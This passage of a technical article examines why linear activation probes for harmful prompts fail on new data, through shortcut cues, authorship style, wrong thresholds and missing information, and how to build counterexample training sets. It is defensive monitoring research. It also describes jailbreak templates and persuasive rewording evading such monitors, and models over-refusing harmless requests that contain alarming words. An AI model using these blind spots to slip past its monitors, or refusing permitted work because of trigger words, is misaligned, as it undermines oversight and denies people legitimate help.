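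| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Recall on the two harmful benchmarks was between 0% and 43%, and larger models didn't reliably improve it. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful set, recall on AdvBench was also low for the three smaller models that Wang and colleagues compared. It was 23% to 33% for probes on the first layer, 32% to 46% for probes on a middle layer, and 33% to 47% for probes on the versions of those models without chat training.

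The upper end of this range agrees with Fomin's result. In both studies, when neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was in the training data, recall reached the mid-forties at best, although Fomin trained on many more datasets.

Wang and colleagues used a fixed threshold and report no AUROC, so the low recall could in principle come from a downward shift of all the scores. But such a shift probably isn't the whole explanation, because in nine of the 14 HarmBench rows the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. At that threshold, it did worse than flagging prompts at random.

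A rough AUROC follows if the scores in each dataset are normally distributed with the same spread. Let a be the share of AdvBench prompts flagged and d the share of Dolly prompts flagged. Then

AUROC ≈ Φ((Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(d)) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before. For AdvBench against Dolly this gives values from about 0.23 to 0.73. The assumption is crude, particularly where a probe flags hardly anything, but it suggests that many of these probes rank new prompts badly as well as having the wrong threshold.

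### Questions against commands

The form of the prompts may explain this result, though Wang and colleagues didn't test that. Nearly all of ForbiddenQuestions and most of BeaverTailsEval are questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands. A probe can therefore separate the training data fairly well by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless. AdvBench's prompts are commands, so this rule would classify them as harmless.

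The two training sets give the idea some support. ForbiddenQuestions is more uniform than BeaverTailsEval, with its repeated "How can I" and "Can you", so probes trained on it should learn the rule more strongly. Those probes had lower recall than the ones trained on BeaverTailsEval in all 14 comparisons. However, the two sets may differ in other ways that matter, such as the topics they cover.

The Dolly results are evidence against the simple rule that the probes flag every question. Many Dolly prompts are questions, but the probes flagged only 5% to 21% of the dataset. Perhaps they respond to a narrower form, such as "How can I", which asks for help with doing something. Or form may matter only in combination with content, so that neither a harmless question nor a harmful command scores high enough to cross the threshold.

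A direct test would be to rewrite the commands in both AdvBench and Alpaca as "How can I" questions. If form explains the failure, recall on AdvBench and false alarms on Alpaca should both rise sharply. Until someone runs this test, the explanation remains an inference from the datasets.

### How recognisable a model's writing is

A language model that writes training prompts is also a source, with its own style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek), collected 11,000 responses from each, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. It was right for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for random guessing.

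Much of the difference was in word choice. Accuracy was still 88.9% with punctuation and formatting removed and the words shuffled. A logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs reached 85.5%, partly by using terms such as "certainly" for ChatGPT and "based on" for Claude.

After another model had paraphrased all the responses, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original author 91.4% of the time. Accuracy was 91.8% after translation into Chinese, and only summarising lowered it much, to 58.1%. Having one model paraphrase every prompt may therefore not hide who wrote each one.

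Sun and colleagues studied models' responses, not prompts written for a training set. Their classifiers did better with more text, up to about 256 tokens, and most harmful requests in benchmarks are much shorter. Even so, the classifiers identified the generating model about half the time from the first token alone. Short synthetic prompts probably have a recognisable style too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

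### Testing for the author

One of Wang and colleagues' training mixtures pairs the model-written Alpaca with the hand-written HarmBench, so authorship predicts the label. Authorship doesn't predict the label in their mixture of HarmBench and Dolly, because people wrote both. The probes separated the classes just as accurately in that mixture, so they had other ways to tell them apart, but this doesn't show whether they used authorship in the Alpaca mixture.

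To find out, a developer can exchange the authors:

1. Have models A and B each write harmful and harmless prompts from the same instructions.
2. Train a probe on A's harmful prompts and B's harmless ones.
3. Test it on new prompts with the same authors, and then on B's harmful prompts and A's harmless ones.

A probe that ignores style should have similar AUROCs on both tests. If it relies on style, the second AUROC will be much lower, and below 0.5 if style outweighs harm. Some models write milder prompts than requested or refuse to write harmful ones, so the labels and severity need checking first. Otherwise, the AUROC could drop simply because B's harmful prompts are harder to detect.

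A hold-one-generator-out test finds habits that distinguish a particular model's harmful prompts from its harmless ones. Several models each write both classes, so authorship can't reveal the label. The developer trains the probe on prompts from all but one model and tests it on prompts from the one left out. For instance, one model might add "without getting caught" to most of its harmful prompts, and a probe that learned this phrase would do worse on another model's prompts. As with datasets, the fair comparison is with a probe trained on the same number of prompts, including some by the held-out model.

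Related generators can make this test too easy. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of training and had their classifier assign its responses to one of the remaining models, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Good performance on Grok's prompts by a probe trained on ChatGPT's would therefore not show that the probe can handle an unfamiliar style. Including some prompts written by people would help.

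### Comparing generators

Checkervarty compared four generating models in October 2026. For each one, Checkervarty trained probes on up to 590 conversations and tested them on four sets of conversations from other sources. The harmful class consisted of replies that could hurt someone. Besides the general instructions described earlier, Checkervarty tried a more detailed version that listed the kinds of conversation in the test. With 590 training conversations, the average AUROCs on Gemma-3-27B were:

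| Generating model | General instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.891 | 0.857 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.894 | 0.907 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0.892 | 0.905 |

The generators' scores differ by 0.02 with the general instructions and by 0.05 with the detailed ones, and a different generator scores lowest each time. Across three monitoring tasks and four probed models, the choice of generator explained almost none of the variation in the AUROC that probes approached as the training set grew. Combining conversations from several generators made little difference for harmful replies but helped with recognising high-stakes situations.

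Probes trained on synthetic conversations fell short of those trained on real data by a similar amount for all four generators. Probes trained on conversations from the test sources reached an AUROC of at least 0.984. The synthetic conversations therefore probably share a weakness that switching generators won't fix. A test that holds out one generator at a time could miss it completely.

These results don't settle the question of authorship, because each generator wrote both the harmful and the harmless conversations. They also concern harmful replies, whereas most harm probes in the earlier sections classify requests.

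Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a more direct transfer test in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They work at Reflection AI, and their probe reads the activations of the company's own language model, Beam, to detect requests for cyber-attacks and help with them. Because the conversations are long and include tool use, they label and score short passages instead of whole ones. Their measure is a partial AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, scaled so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

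They trained one probe on conversations generated by Beam and another on conversations generated by DeepSeek V4.1, then tested both on new conversations from each model:

| Training conversations | Test on Beam | Test on DeepSeek V4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 0.897 | 0.919 |

Changing the generator lowered performance by 0.029 in one direction (95% interval 0.018 to 0.040) and not at all in the other. The effect is small, but the test was fairly easy. The same automated red-teaming system produced all the conversations, and each training set had about 150,000 or more labelled passages, several hundred times as many examples as Checkervarty used. A probe trained on a small set might depend more on patterns specific to one generator.

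Direct evidence about authorship in harm probes is therefore limited. Neither experiment gives the two classes different authors and then swaps the authors. The closest result is still the spam experiment by Tyagi and Heimersheim, which leaves open whether style or near-duplicates caused the problem.

### Synthetic and deployment data

Alfano and colleagues also break down their main results by source. Their final probe trained on a mixture of synthetic conversations, deployment data and conversations from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. They set one threshold to flag about 1% of benign validation conversations and another to flag about 5%, and applied both unchanged to new conversations from every source:

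| Source | Harmful detected, 1% setting | Benign flagged, 1% setting | Harmful detected, 5% setting | Benign flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 92.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 1.8% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 3.6% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

On deployment data, the probe missed more harmful conversations and raised more false alarms than on synthetic data. A uniform shift in the scores would have improved one of these two rates, so the probe must separate harmful from benign conversations less well on deployment data. The Gray Swan numbers are less certain, because the 19.3% has a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

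This difference alone isn't evidence of a shortcut. The training set contained 27,994 deployment conversations and 17,212 synthetic ones, so deployment data was well represented. Real conversations may simply be more ambiguous than those a red-teaming system builds around a chosen objective.

Another experiment comes closer to separating difficulty from unfamiliarity. Alfano and colleagues trained the same type of probe on synthetic conversations only, using about as many labelled passages as in a comparable mixture of all sources. These are the partial AUROCs:

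| Training data | Test on synthetic | Test on deployment and vendor data |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| All sources | 0.930 | 0.836 |

The probe trained only on synthetic data scored 0.239 lower on the other sources than on new synthetic conversations. Including those sources in training recovered 0.138 of this, more than half, and lowered the synthetic test score by 0.007. The recovered part of the loss came from gaps in the synthetic data or misleading patterns in it, and the experiment can't separate the two. The remaining 0.10 probably reflects harder conversations, though more training data from those sources might reduce it. Two other types of probe also improved on the deployment and vendor data, by 0.127 and 0.088.

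## Working out what a failed test means

A probe that misses most of HarmBench, or keeps flagging prompts after a content swap, may have failed for any of three reasons:

- Missing information: at the layer and token that the probe reads, the activations don't encode harm separately from its usual cues. No training set could fix this.
- Wrong direction: the activations do encode harm, but the training set let the probe rely on cues instead.
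- Wrong threshold: the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores have shifted and the threshold no longer falls between the classes.

To help tell these apart, the developer can measure the old probe's AUROC on the kind of prompt it failed on. They can then train a new probe on matched pairs of that kind, using the same layer and token, and measure its AUROC on other pairs.

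| Explanation | Old probe's AUROC | New probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High |
| Wrong direction | Low | High |
| Missing information | Low | Low |

A probe can have both a wrong direction and a wrong threshold, so fixing one may leave errors that come from the other.

### Checking the threshold

The threshold is the easiest thing to check because checking it doesn't require a new probe. When Tsatsos moved probes from base models to derived ones, their AUROC on XSTest hardly changed, but the share of OR-Bench's harmless prompts the probes flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

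*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that stay fixed while the underlying language model changes. Measuring the false positive rate at the deployed threshold caught most of the damaging updates, while checking the ranking missed most of them. A threshold can also fail without any update. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that curated instructions differ from what real users write, so a threshold set on curated instructions may flag a very different share of real users' prompts.

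The AUROC limits how much a new threshold can achieve. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the lowest possible average of the miss rate and the false positive rate is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

This is 5% for an AUROC of 0.99, 18% for 0.90 and 36% for 0.70. Flagging at random gives 50%.

Schwarz tested five probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. Their AUROCs were at least 0.996 when separating new AdvBench prompts from XSTest's safe ones, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the 70 main matched pairs. At their original thresholds, their average error on the pairs was 37% to 50%, nearly all of it from false alarms. Schwarz then chose new thresholds on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest, in rotation. The error fell to between 23% and 33%, so the original thresholds caused some of the error, but most of it remained.

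The kind of error a probe makes is weak evidence of its cause. Schwarz's five probes used the difference between class averages and flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. Other classifiers trained on the same prompts flagged at most 21% of those harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

In Fomin's test on held-out datasets, lowering the threshold from the default probability of 0.5 to 0.01, the best single value, raised the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Fomin found this threshold on the same held-out prompts, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably gain less. For the probes that Wang and colleagues tested on new datasets, the rough AUROCs of 0.23 to 0.73 calculated earlier suggest that no threshold would have worked well.

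### Training a new probe on the pairs

For three models, Schwarz also trained new probes on the matched pairs. On held-out pairs, these probes had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 and average errors of 4% to 11%. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate these requests. But the new probes read a different layer and token from the old ones, so the new labels may not account for the whole improvement.

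We can't tell from these 70 pairs whether the new probes detect harm or only a cue in the wording. Word counts alone reached 0.955 on the same pairs. When Schwarz added activations to text-only features, the estimated gains were slightly negative, with intervals that included zero.

Two further results make the wrong-direction explanation more likely. First, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets, of 120 and 217 pairs, without training on them. A cue specific to the original 70 pairs would not have transferred this well, although a habit of the language models that wrote the pairs might have. Second, text-only classifiers trained on each set's own pairs scored between 0.865 and 0.955 across Schwarz's four sets.

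Schwarz also fitted a direction to 3,008 other requests, from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, correcting for how the activations vary within each class. This direction ranked all 70 pairs correctly in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974. Schwarz used no labels from the pairs to fit it, so it couldn't have learned a cue that exists only in them. But it used an average over the user's tokens, while the original probes used the maximum, so again the training data wasn't the only difference.

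### Clusters in a plot

The case for missing information rests largely on plots by Wang and colleagues, in which swapped prompts fell close to the harmful originals and prompts from other datasets formed separate clusters. They conclude that structure influences the activations more than meaning does.

The plots show only the first two principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and harm may be easy to read from another direction. Suppose an activation has three independent coordinates: phrasing with a variance of 25, length with a variance of 16, and harm, which is +1 or −1 plus noise with a variance of 0.04. The plot then shows only phrasing and length. A content swap changes neither, so the original and the swapped prompt land on the same point in the plot, even though a probe that reads the harm coordinate would almost never make a mistake.

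Real activations look somewhat like this. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a harm direction in 12 small models and compared it with the leading principal component of harmless prompts. The average angle between them was 82 degrees, so the component captured about 2% of the harm direction's squared length. As a detector, the component had an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.975 for the difference between class averages. The plots by Wang and colleagues mix harmful and harmless prompts, so their components may lie closer to the harm direction.

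Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from a similar plot in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*. They plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Wang and colleagues used, and saw safe and unsafe requests separate in the later layers. They took this as a sign that the model recognises unsafe instructions. But the two sets of requests may also have differed in phrasing, so neither plot shows what a linear probe could read.

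Wang and colleagues also argue that the fault is "inherent to the probing paradigm", because a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network all failed on swapped prompts. But all three were trained on the same data. If phrasing predicts the label in that data, any classifier that fits it well can learn to rely on phrasing. The claim would need evidence that a probe still fails after training on data in which phrasing doesn't predict the label.

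### Asking the model directly

Wang and colleagues also asked the same three models whether prompts were safe, without any probe or training examples. The models correctly classified 99.8% to 100% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts, 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench prompts and 96.5% to 99.5% of HarmBench prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but that the probes fail to use this understanding.

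The answers do tell us something about linear readouts. With the token scores u_v·x from the logit lens, a model's choice between "safe" and "unsafe" depends on the sign of

(u_unsafe − u_safe)·x

Asking the model whether a request is safe amounts to applying a linear probe with weights that the model already has. A correct answer means that the verdict was linearly readable at the point where the model gave it. But a harm probe normally reads an activation from the request alone, and the model may not compute a verdict until asked for one.

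A bigger limitation is that the test used the original datasets rather than the swapped prompts that the probes had failed on. Word counts also did very well on those datasets, so a model that only looked for alarming words could have passed. Asking the model about the swapped prompts would be a much better test, and it would also reveal swaps that had left a request harmful.

In Schwarz's paired test, Qwen2.5-32B picked the harmful request in 95% of the unedited pairs, while its probe had an AUROC of 0.824. Much of this apparent gap may come from the difference between the two tasks. Pair ranking is the fairer comparison, and a probe on the same model correctly ranked 65 of a separate set of 70 pairs (93%).

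### Directions for harmfulness

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent harm or only their own tendency to refuse. Because harmfulness and refusal usually coincide, they examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's message, the model's representations of these exceptions were closer to those of other requests of the same harmfulness. At the last token of the whole input, which includes the markers that open the reply, they were closer to those of requests that the model had treated the same way.

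They then tested whether the model uses the difference:

1. Subtract the average activation of harmless requests from that of harmful ones, at the last token of the message. This gives a harmfulness direction.
2. Tell the model that a user wants to make a cake, and ask whether the request could cause harm. It should answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.
3. Add the harmfulness direction to the activations while the model reads the request. The answer tends to change from "No" to "Certainly".
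4. Add a refusal direction instead. The answer generally remains "No".

Subtracting the harmfulness direction from a request to make a bomb had the reverse effect, changing "Certainly" to "No". Zhao and colleagues report in their slides that the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

This is causal evidence, which no probe's accuracy can provide, that changes along the direction affect the model's judgement of harm. The direction may still include cues, because a difference of averages includes everything that differs between the classes. In the two-feature model, that difference was (2, 4), with twice as much cue as harm. Adding a vector that partly means "alarming word" might also make a model answer "Certainly". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, so a probe trained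 on a few categories may miss others even without a shortcut.

The direction performs poorly as a detector when the wording is misleading. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard, which checks whether a prompt's activations are more similar to the harmful average or the harmless one. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested it on 2,248 reworded prompts, including harmful requests with persuasive justifications and Alpaca instructions with alarming words added. These are the median AUROCs over 15 models for methods trained on 2,000 examples per class, with activations read at the last token of the message:

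| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.75 |
| Sentence embeddings with logistic regression | 0.794 |
| Linear probe | 0.809 |

The published version of Latent Guard, with 100 examples per class, had a median of 0.62 and scored below the word counts in every model. A new threshold wouldn't have helped much, because on harmful and harmless requests in the same style of jailbreak, its miss rate and false positive rate added up to between 78% and 96%, compared with 100% for random flagging.

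The linear probe did much better than Latent Guard with the same examples, which suggests that part of Latent Guard's problem was its direction, although the probe also used one selected layer, whereas Latent Guard averages over all of them. But the probe was barely ahead of the sentence embeddings, so a small, separate text model could detect most of what it did. The clearest exception was persuasive framing, where the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embeddings' and the probe led in all 15 models. This result and the lead of Tsatsos's probes over word counts on XSTest are the best evidence here that activations contain usable information about harm beyond what simple text features capture.

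Llorente-Saguer's results look better at first. A direction fitted to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts distinguished harmful prompts from XSTest's safe prompts with an average AUROC of 0.979 for HarmBench and 0.975 for JailbreakBench. Llorente-Saguer also removed an unusually clear formatting cue before fitting. Every AdvBench prompt in the sample ended in punctuation and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so final punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99.

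But the harmful and harmless test prompts came from different datasets. Schwarz's five probes, which adapted this method, flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts but most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. A high AUROC against XSTest therefore doesn't show that a direction separates harm from topic.

The harm direction also depends on how the probe reads the tokens, so there is no single one. Using the same inputs and layer, Llorente-Saguer got one direction by taking the maximum over tokens and another, about 73 degrees away, by reading only the last token. A probe's failure at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

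### The same model with different training data

If missing information explained the failures that Wang and colleagues found on new datasets, other probes on the same model should fail too. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The probes caught 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench, although neither benchmark was in the training data.

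The training data came from Han and colleagues, who wanted their probes to ignore writing style and sentence structure. They took harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one as a harmless request with the same structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for homemade desserts to serve at a party. They added ordinary questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

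| | Wang and colleagues | Doda |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions | SORRY-Bench |
| Harmless training prompts | Alpaca | Rewrites with the same structure, and SQuAD questions |
| Training prompts in total | At most 800 | About 8,800 |
| Threshold | The classifier's default boundary | The default probability of 0.5 |
| Recall on AdvBench and HarmBench | 0% to 43% | 96% to 100% |
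| XSTest safe prompts flagged | 40% to 80% | 23% to 36% |

Both used default thresholds, so a deliberately lenient threshold doesn't explain the difference. The narrow middle layer of 64 units in Doda's probes doesn't explain it either, because in Han and colleagues' own tests this design had an F1 score of 85.4, against 84.2 for a purely linear probe.

The XSTest results make it unlikely that the probes achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything, although Doda doesn't report how often they flag ordinary prompts. Combining the lowest recall (96.2%) with the highest false positive rate (36%) in the formula from the previous section gives an AUROC of about 0.93. This estimate is rough, and it compares prompts from different sources, but it is far above the estimates for Wang and colleagues.

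The comparison is strong evidence that Llama-3.1-8B's activations contain enough information to detect plain harmful requests from new benchmarks. It doesn't show which change in the training data mattered most. Doda's training set had matched phrasing, but it was also about ten times as large and covered more kinds of harm. Many of its harmful prompts may have been commands like AdvBench's. The probes may also have read a different token. Doda reports no check for requests that SORRY-Bench shares with the other benchmarks.

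The false alarms on XSTest fit the wrong-direction explanation. Han and colleagues' rewrites kept the phrasing but replaced the harmful words, so such words still predicted the label almost perfectly. A probe trained on this data is likely to rely on them rather than on phrasing. Han and colleagues' own system wrongly flagged harmless questions, including "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?"

Doda's probes also missed 13% to 36% of SORRY-Bench requests inside jailbreak templates, compared with about 5% of the same requests without the templates. Doda argues that the threshold isn't the main problem, since lowering it would cause more false alarms on XSTest. Widening the middle layer from 64 to 1,024 units didn't reliably help either.

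Reading more tokens recovered most of the missed jailbreaks. In those where Doda could locate the original request, the probe always scored some part of the request high but scored the end of the prompt low. Taking the highest score over all tokens was useless because it also flagged every XSTest prompt. A model of how activations change from token to token, trained on the same plain prompts, recovered 90% to 94% of the missed jailbreaks and flagged only 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts.

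This suggests that the last token was a poor place to read. But Doda's test had no harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so the new detector may partly be responding to the templates. Mishra and colleagues did include such requests, and a linear probe flagged 59% of them when they set its threshold on harmless prompts with alarming words.

### From results to a diagnosis

Before using the table, the developer should have people check the labels of the failed prompts, because wrong labels can make it seem that information is missing. Some labels also depend on facts that no probe can recover from the prompt alone, such as whether a user has permission to test a computer system. The tests are listed in the order they should be run.

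| Test | Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe's AUROC on the kind of prompt that failed, with both classes from one source | High | Wrong threshold | Reset the threshold on labelled prompts like those in use, then check it on new ones |
| Old probe's AUROC on the same prompts | Low | Wrong direction or missing information | Train a new probe and a text-only baseline on matched pairs |
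| New probe and text-only baseline on held-out pairs | Probe high, baseline clearly lower | Wrong direction | Rebuild the training set |
| New probe and text-only baseline on held-out pairs | Both high | Undecided, since the pairs may contain a cue | Test both on pairs from another source |
| New probe on held-out pairs | Low | Information missing at this layer and token | Train probes at other layers and tokens |
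| Probes at other layers and tokens | One is high and clearly ahead of the baseline | Wrong place to read | Move the probe there |
| Direct question to the model about the same requests, one at a time | Model right, all linear probes low | The model needs the question to reach a verdict, or the information isn't linearly readable | Try a nonlinear probe, or use the model's own answer |
| Direct question to the model about the same requests, one at a time | Model often wrong, all probes low | The model doesn't make the distinction | Use a stronger model or a separate safety classifier |

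## Building a training set without the shortcut

When a probe has learned the wrong direction, more training prompts of the same kind won't help, because the cue predicts the label in those too. The developer has to add counterexamples, meaning harmful prompts without the cue and harmless prompts with it, since the training set has few of either.

### How many counterexamples are enough

The two-feature model, in which harm h averages ±1 and the cue c averages ±2 with noise of variance 1, gives a rough answer. So far, every harmful training prompt had the cue and no harmless one did. Suppose instead that a share q of the harmful prompts lack the cue and the same share of the harmless prompts have it.

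Among harmful prompts, the average of c falls from 2 to

2(1 − q) − 2q = 2(1 − 2q)

and among harmless prompts it is the negative of this. The variance of c within each class rises, because each class now contains some prompts near +2 and some near −2:

(1 + 4) − 4(1 − 2q)² = 1 + 16q(1 − q)

The linear discriminant weights each feature by its mean over its variance. Harm keeps a weight of 1, so the cue's weight relative to harm is

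k = 2(1 − 2q) / (1 + 16q(1 − q))

With q = 10%, for example, k = 1.6/2.44 ≈ 0.66.

On the reversed test set, where only the harmless prompts have the cue, the score h + kc averages 1 − 2k for harmful prompts and −1 + 2k for harmless ones. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean 2 − 4k and variance 2(1 + k²), so

AUROC = Φ((2 − 4k) / √(2(1 + k²)))

The last column of the table is for mixed traffic in which 10% of the prompts in each class break the link between cue and label. In this traffic, 81% of harmful-harmless pairs look like the original training data and 1% are reversed. In the other 18%, both prompts have the cue or neither does. The overall AUROC is the weighted average of the AUROCs for these three cases.

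| Training prompts that break the link | Cue's weight relative to harm | AUROC, reversed test set | AUROC, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Making one training prompt in ten a counterexample cuts the cue's weight by two thirds, but the probe still usually ranks harmful prompts below safe ones in the reversed set. The AUROC on that set passes 0.5 only when about 14% of the training prompts are counterexamples, or 19% if the cue is extremely strong. Adding XSTest's 250 safe prompts to a training set of 10,000 would therefore do little. Raising the share of counterexamples from 10% to 25% doubles the AUROC on the reversed set and barely lowers performance on mixed traffic. At 50%, the probe stops using the cue entirely, so it does worse on traffic where the cue is informative.

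The training set needs both harmless prompts with the cue and harmful prompts without it. Suppose half of the harmless prompts have the cue, but every harmful prompt still has it. A quarter of the training set breaks the link, as in the third row, but the cue's weight is 0.33 instead of 0.25. With the threshold halfway between the class averages, the probe catches 50% of harmful prompts without the cue, compared with 69% when the counterexamples are split evenly. It raises slightly fewer false alarms on harmless prompts with the cue (26% against 31%). A developer who adds only harmless counterexamples will see false alarms fall and may not notice how many harmful prompts the probe still misses.

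These percentages are only a guide. Real prompts have many cues at once, and logistic regression would give somewhat different weights from the linear discriminant here, because c is no longer normally distributed within each class.

### The procedure

1. List the cues. Take the most predictive words from the text-only baseline, and record each prompt's length, form, topic, punctuation, dataset and author.
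2. For every cue, count the prompts in each of the four cells.
3. Write new prompts for the sparse cells, harmful ones as well as harmless ones.
4. Have the same person or model write both classes.
5. Give both classes the same lengths, topics and templates, most simply by writing matched pairs.
6. Have someone label the new prompts without knowing which label the writer intended.
7. Count the cells again, retrain the probe, and repeat the tests that the old one failed.

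Here is what step 2 might look like for an invented set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts:

| Cue | Harmful, with cue | Harmful, without | Harmless, with cue | Harmless, without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 420 | 80 | 15 | 485 | 170 |
| Phrased as a question | 450 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 36 |
| Under 15 words | 400 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 2.7 |
| Ends in punctuation | 500 | 0 | 120 | 380 | infinite |

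The odds ratio is the product of the two cells that follow the pattern divided by the product of the two that break it. A value of 1 means the cue doesn't predict the label. A value far below 1 is as bad as one far above it, because the cue then predicts the harmless label.

Final punctuation is the worst problem in this set because every harmful prompt has it, although trigger words are the most obvious one. Punctuation is also the easiest to fix, by adding or deleting it at random in both classes. For trigger words, 95 of the 1,000 prompts are either harmful without one or harmless with one, which is close to the 10% row of the earlier table. Bringing the odds ratio down to 1 by adding only harmless prompts with trigger words would take about 2,500 new prompts. Adding both kinds would take 810, of which 340 are harmful prompts without a trigger word and 470 are harmless prompts with one.

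The new prompts have their own cues, so the developer has to recount after each addition. If all 470 new harmless prompts are questions, for example, they also change the second row. Filling cells one cue at a time also doesn't balance combinations of cues. Ten cues can combine in 1,024 ways, and a probe could learn that short questions with a trigger word are harmful even if none of those three features predicts the label alone. Matched pairs are the practical answer, because the two prompts in a pair share every cue that the edit doesn't change, including cues that nobody has listed.

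For steps 4 and 5, Checkervarty's more detailed instructions are a useful example. Each one describes a kind of conversation broadly enough to cover both classes, then specifies the one class the generator should produce. For instance, the description of an interpersonal dilemma covers both advice that keeps people safe and advice that leads someone to lose a relationship or a livelihood. The general instructions also list 25 openings from earlier conversations that the generator should avoid.

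Many chat models refuse to write harmful requests, so developers may be tempted to collect them elsewhere. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* avoids this problem for chemical weapons by using a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4, which lacks the usual training to refuse. If people wrote the harmful prompts, the same people should write the harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues report that the cybersecurity experts who produced the short attack prompts at Google also curated the harmless lookalikes.

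### Pairs and flagged words

There is little direct evidence that such data fixes a harm probe. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a probe on harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary. In a pilot study, this method did substantially better than ordinary training when the probes were tested on pairs of this type. But the test pairs were made in the same way as the training pairs, so the probe may have learned a cue introduced by that process. Schwarz's probes are better evidence because they did well on two sets of pairs that they weren't trained on, though language models wrote all of those pairs.

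A larger experiment concerns reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, wanted to stop such models from refusing harmless requests with alarming words. They did this in three steps:

1. Mask each word of a harmful request in turn, and measure how much this changes the probability of the model's refusal.
2. Take the words with the largest effect, and have GPT-4o write harmless requests that contain them.
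3. Add these requests to the training data, with helpful answers.

They also tried other ways to choose the words. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on example answers. The first column of numbers shows averages over three sets of harmless requests, and the second shows averages over three sets of harmful ones.

| Words in the added harmless requests | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests resisted |
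|---|---|---|
| No requests added | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| Random words | 35.3% | 80.2% |
| Words with the largest gradient | 34.3% | 80.1% |
| Words that receive the most attention | 32.7% | 85.3% |
| Words whose masking changes the refusal most | 28.0% | 85.9% |

Even random words achieved about two thirds of the reduction in refusals, so much of the benefit came from simply adding harmless requests. Choosing the words by masking reduced refusals further and weakened resistance to harmful requests less. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores for its own answers, the same method cut refusals of harmless requests from 74.3% to 28.7%, while resistance fell only from 99.9% to 98.4%.

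The method would carry over easily to a probe. The developer masks each word of a harmful prompt in turn, recomputes the activations and records how far the probe's score falls. Unlike the text-only baseline, this finds the words the probe uses. The size of the improvement may not carry over, because Liu and colleagues trained the whole language model, whereas a probe can only reweight fixed activations.

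### Crossing jailbreak form with harm

Jailbreaks add another cue. If every role-play or elaborate cover story in the training data hides a harmful request, the form alone predicts the label. WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced for training chat models, fills all four cells:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Jailbreak form | 82,728 | 78,706 |

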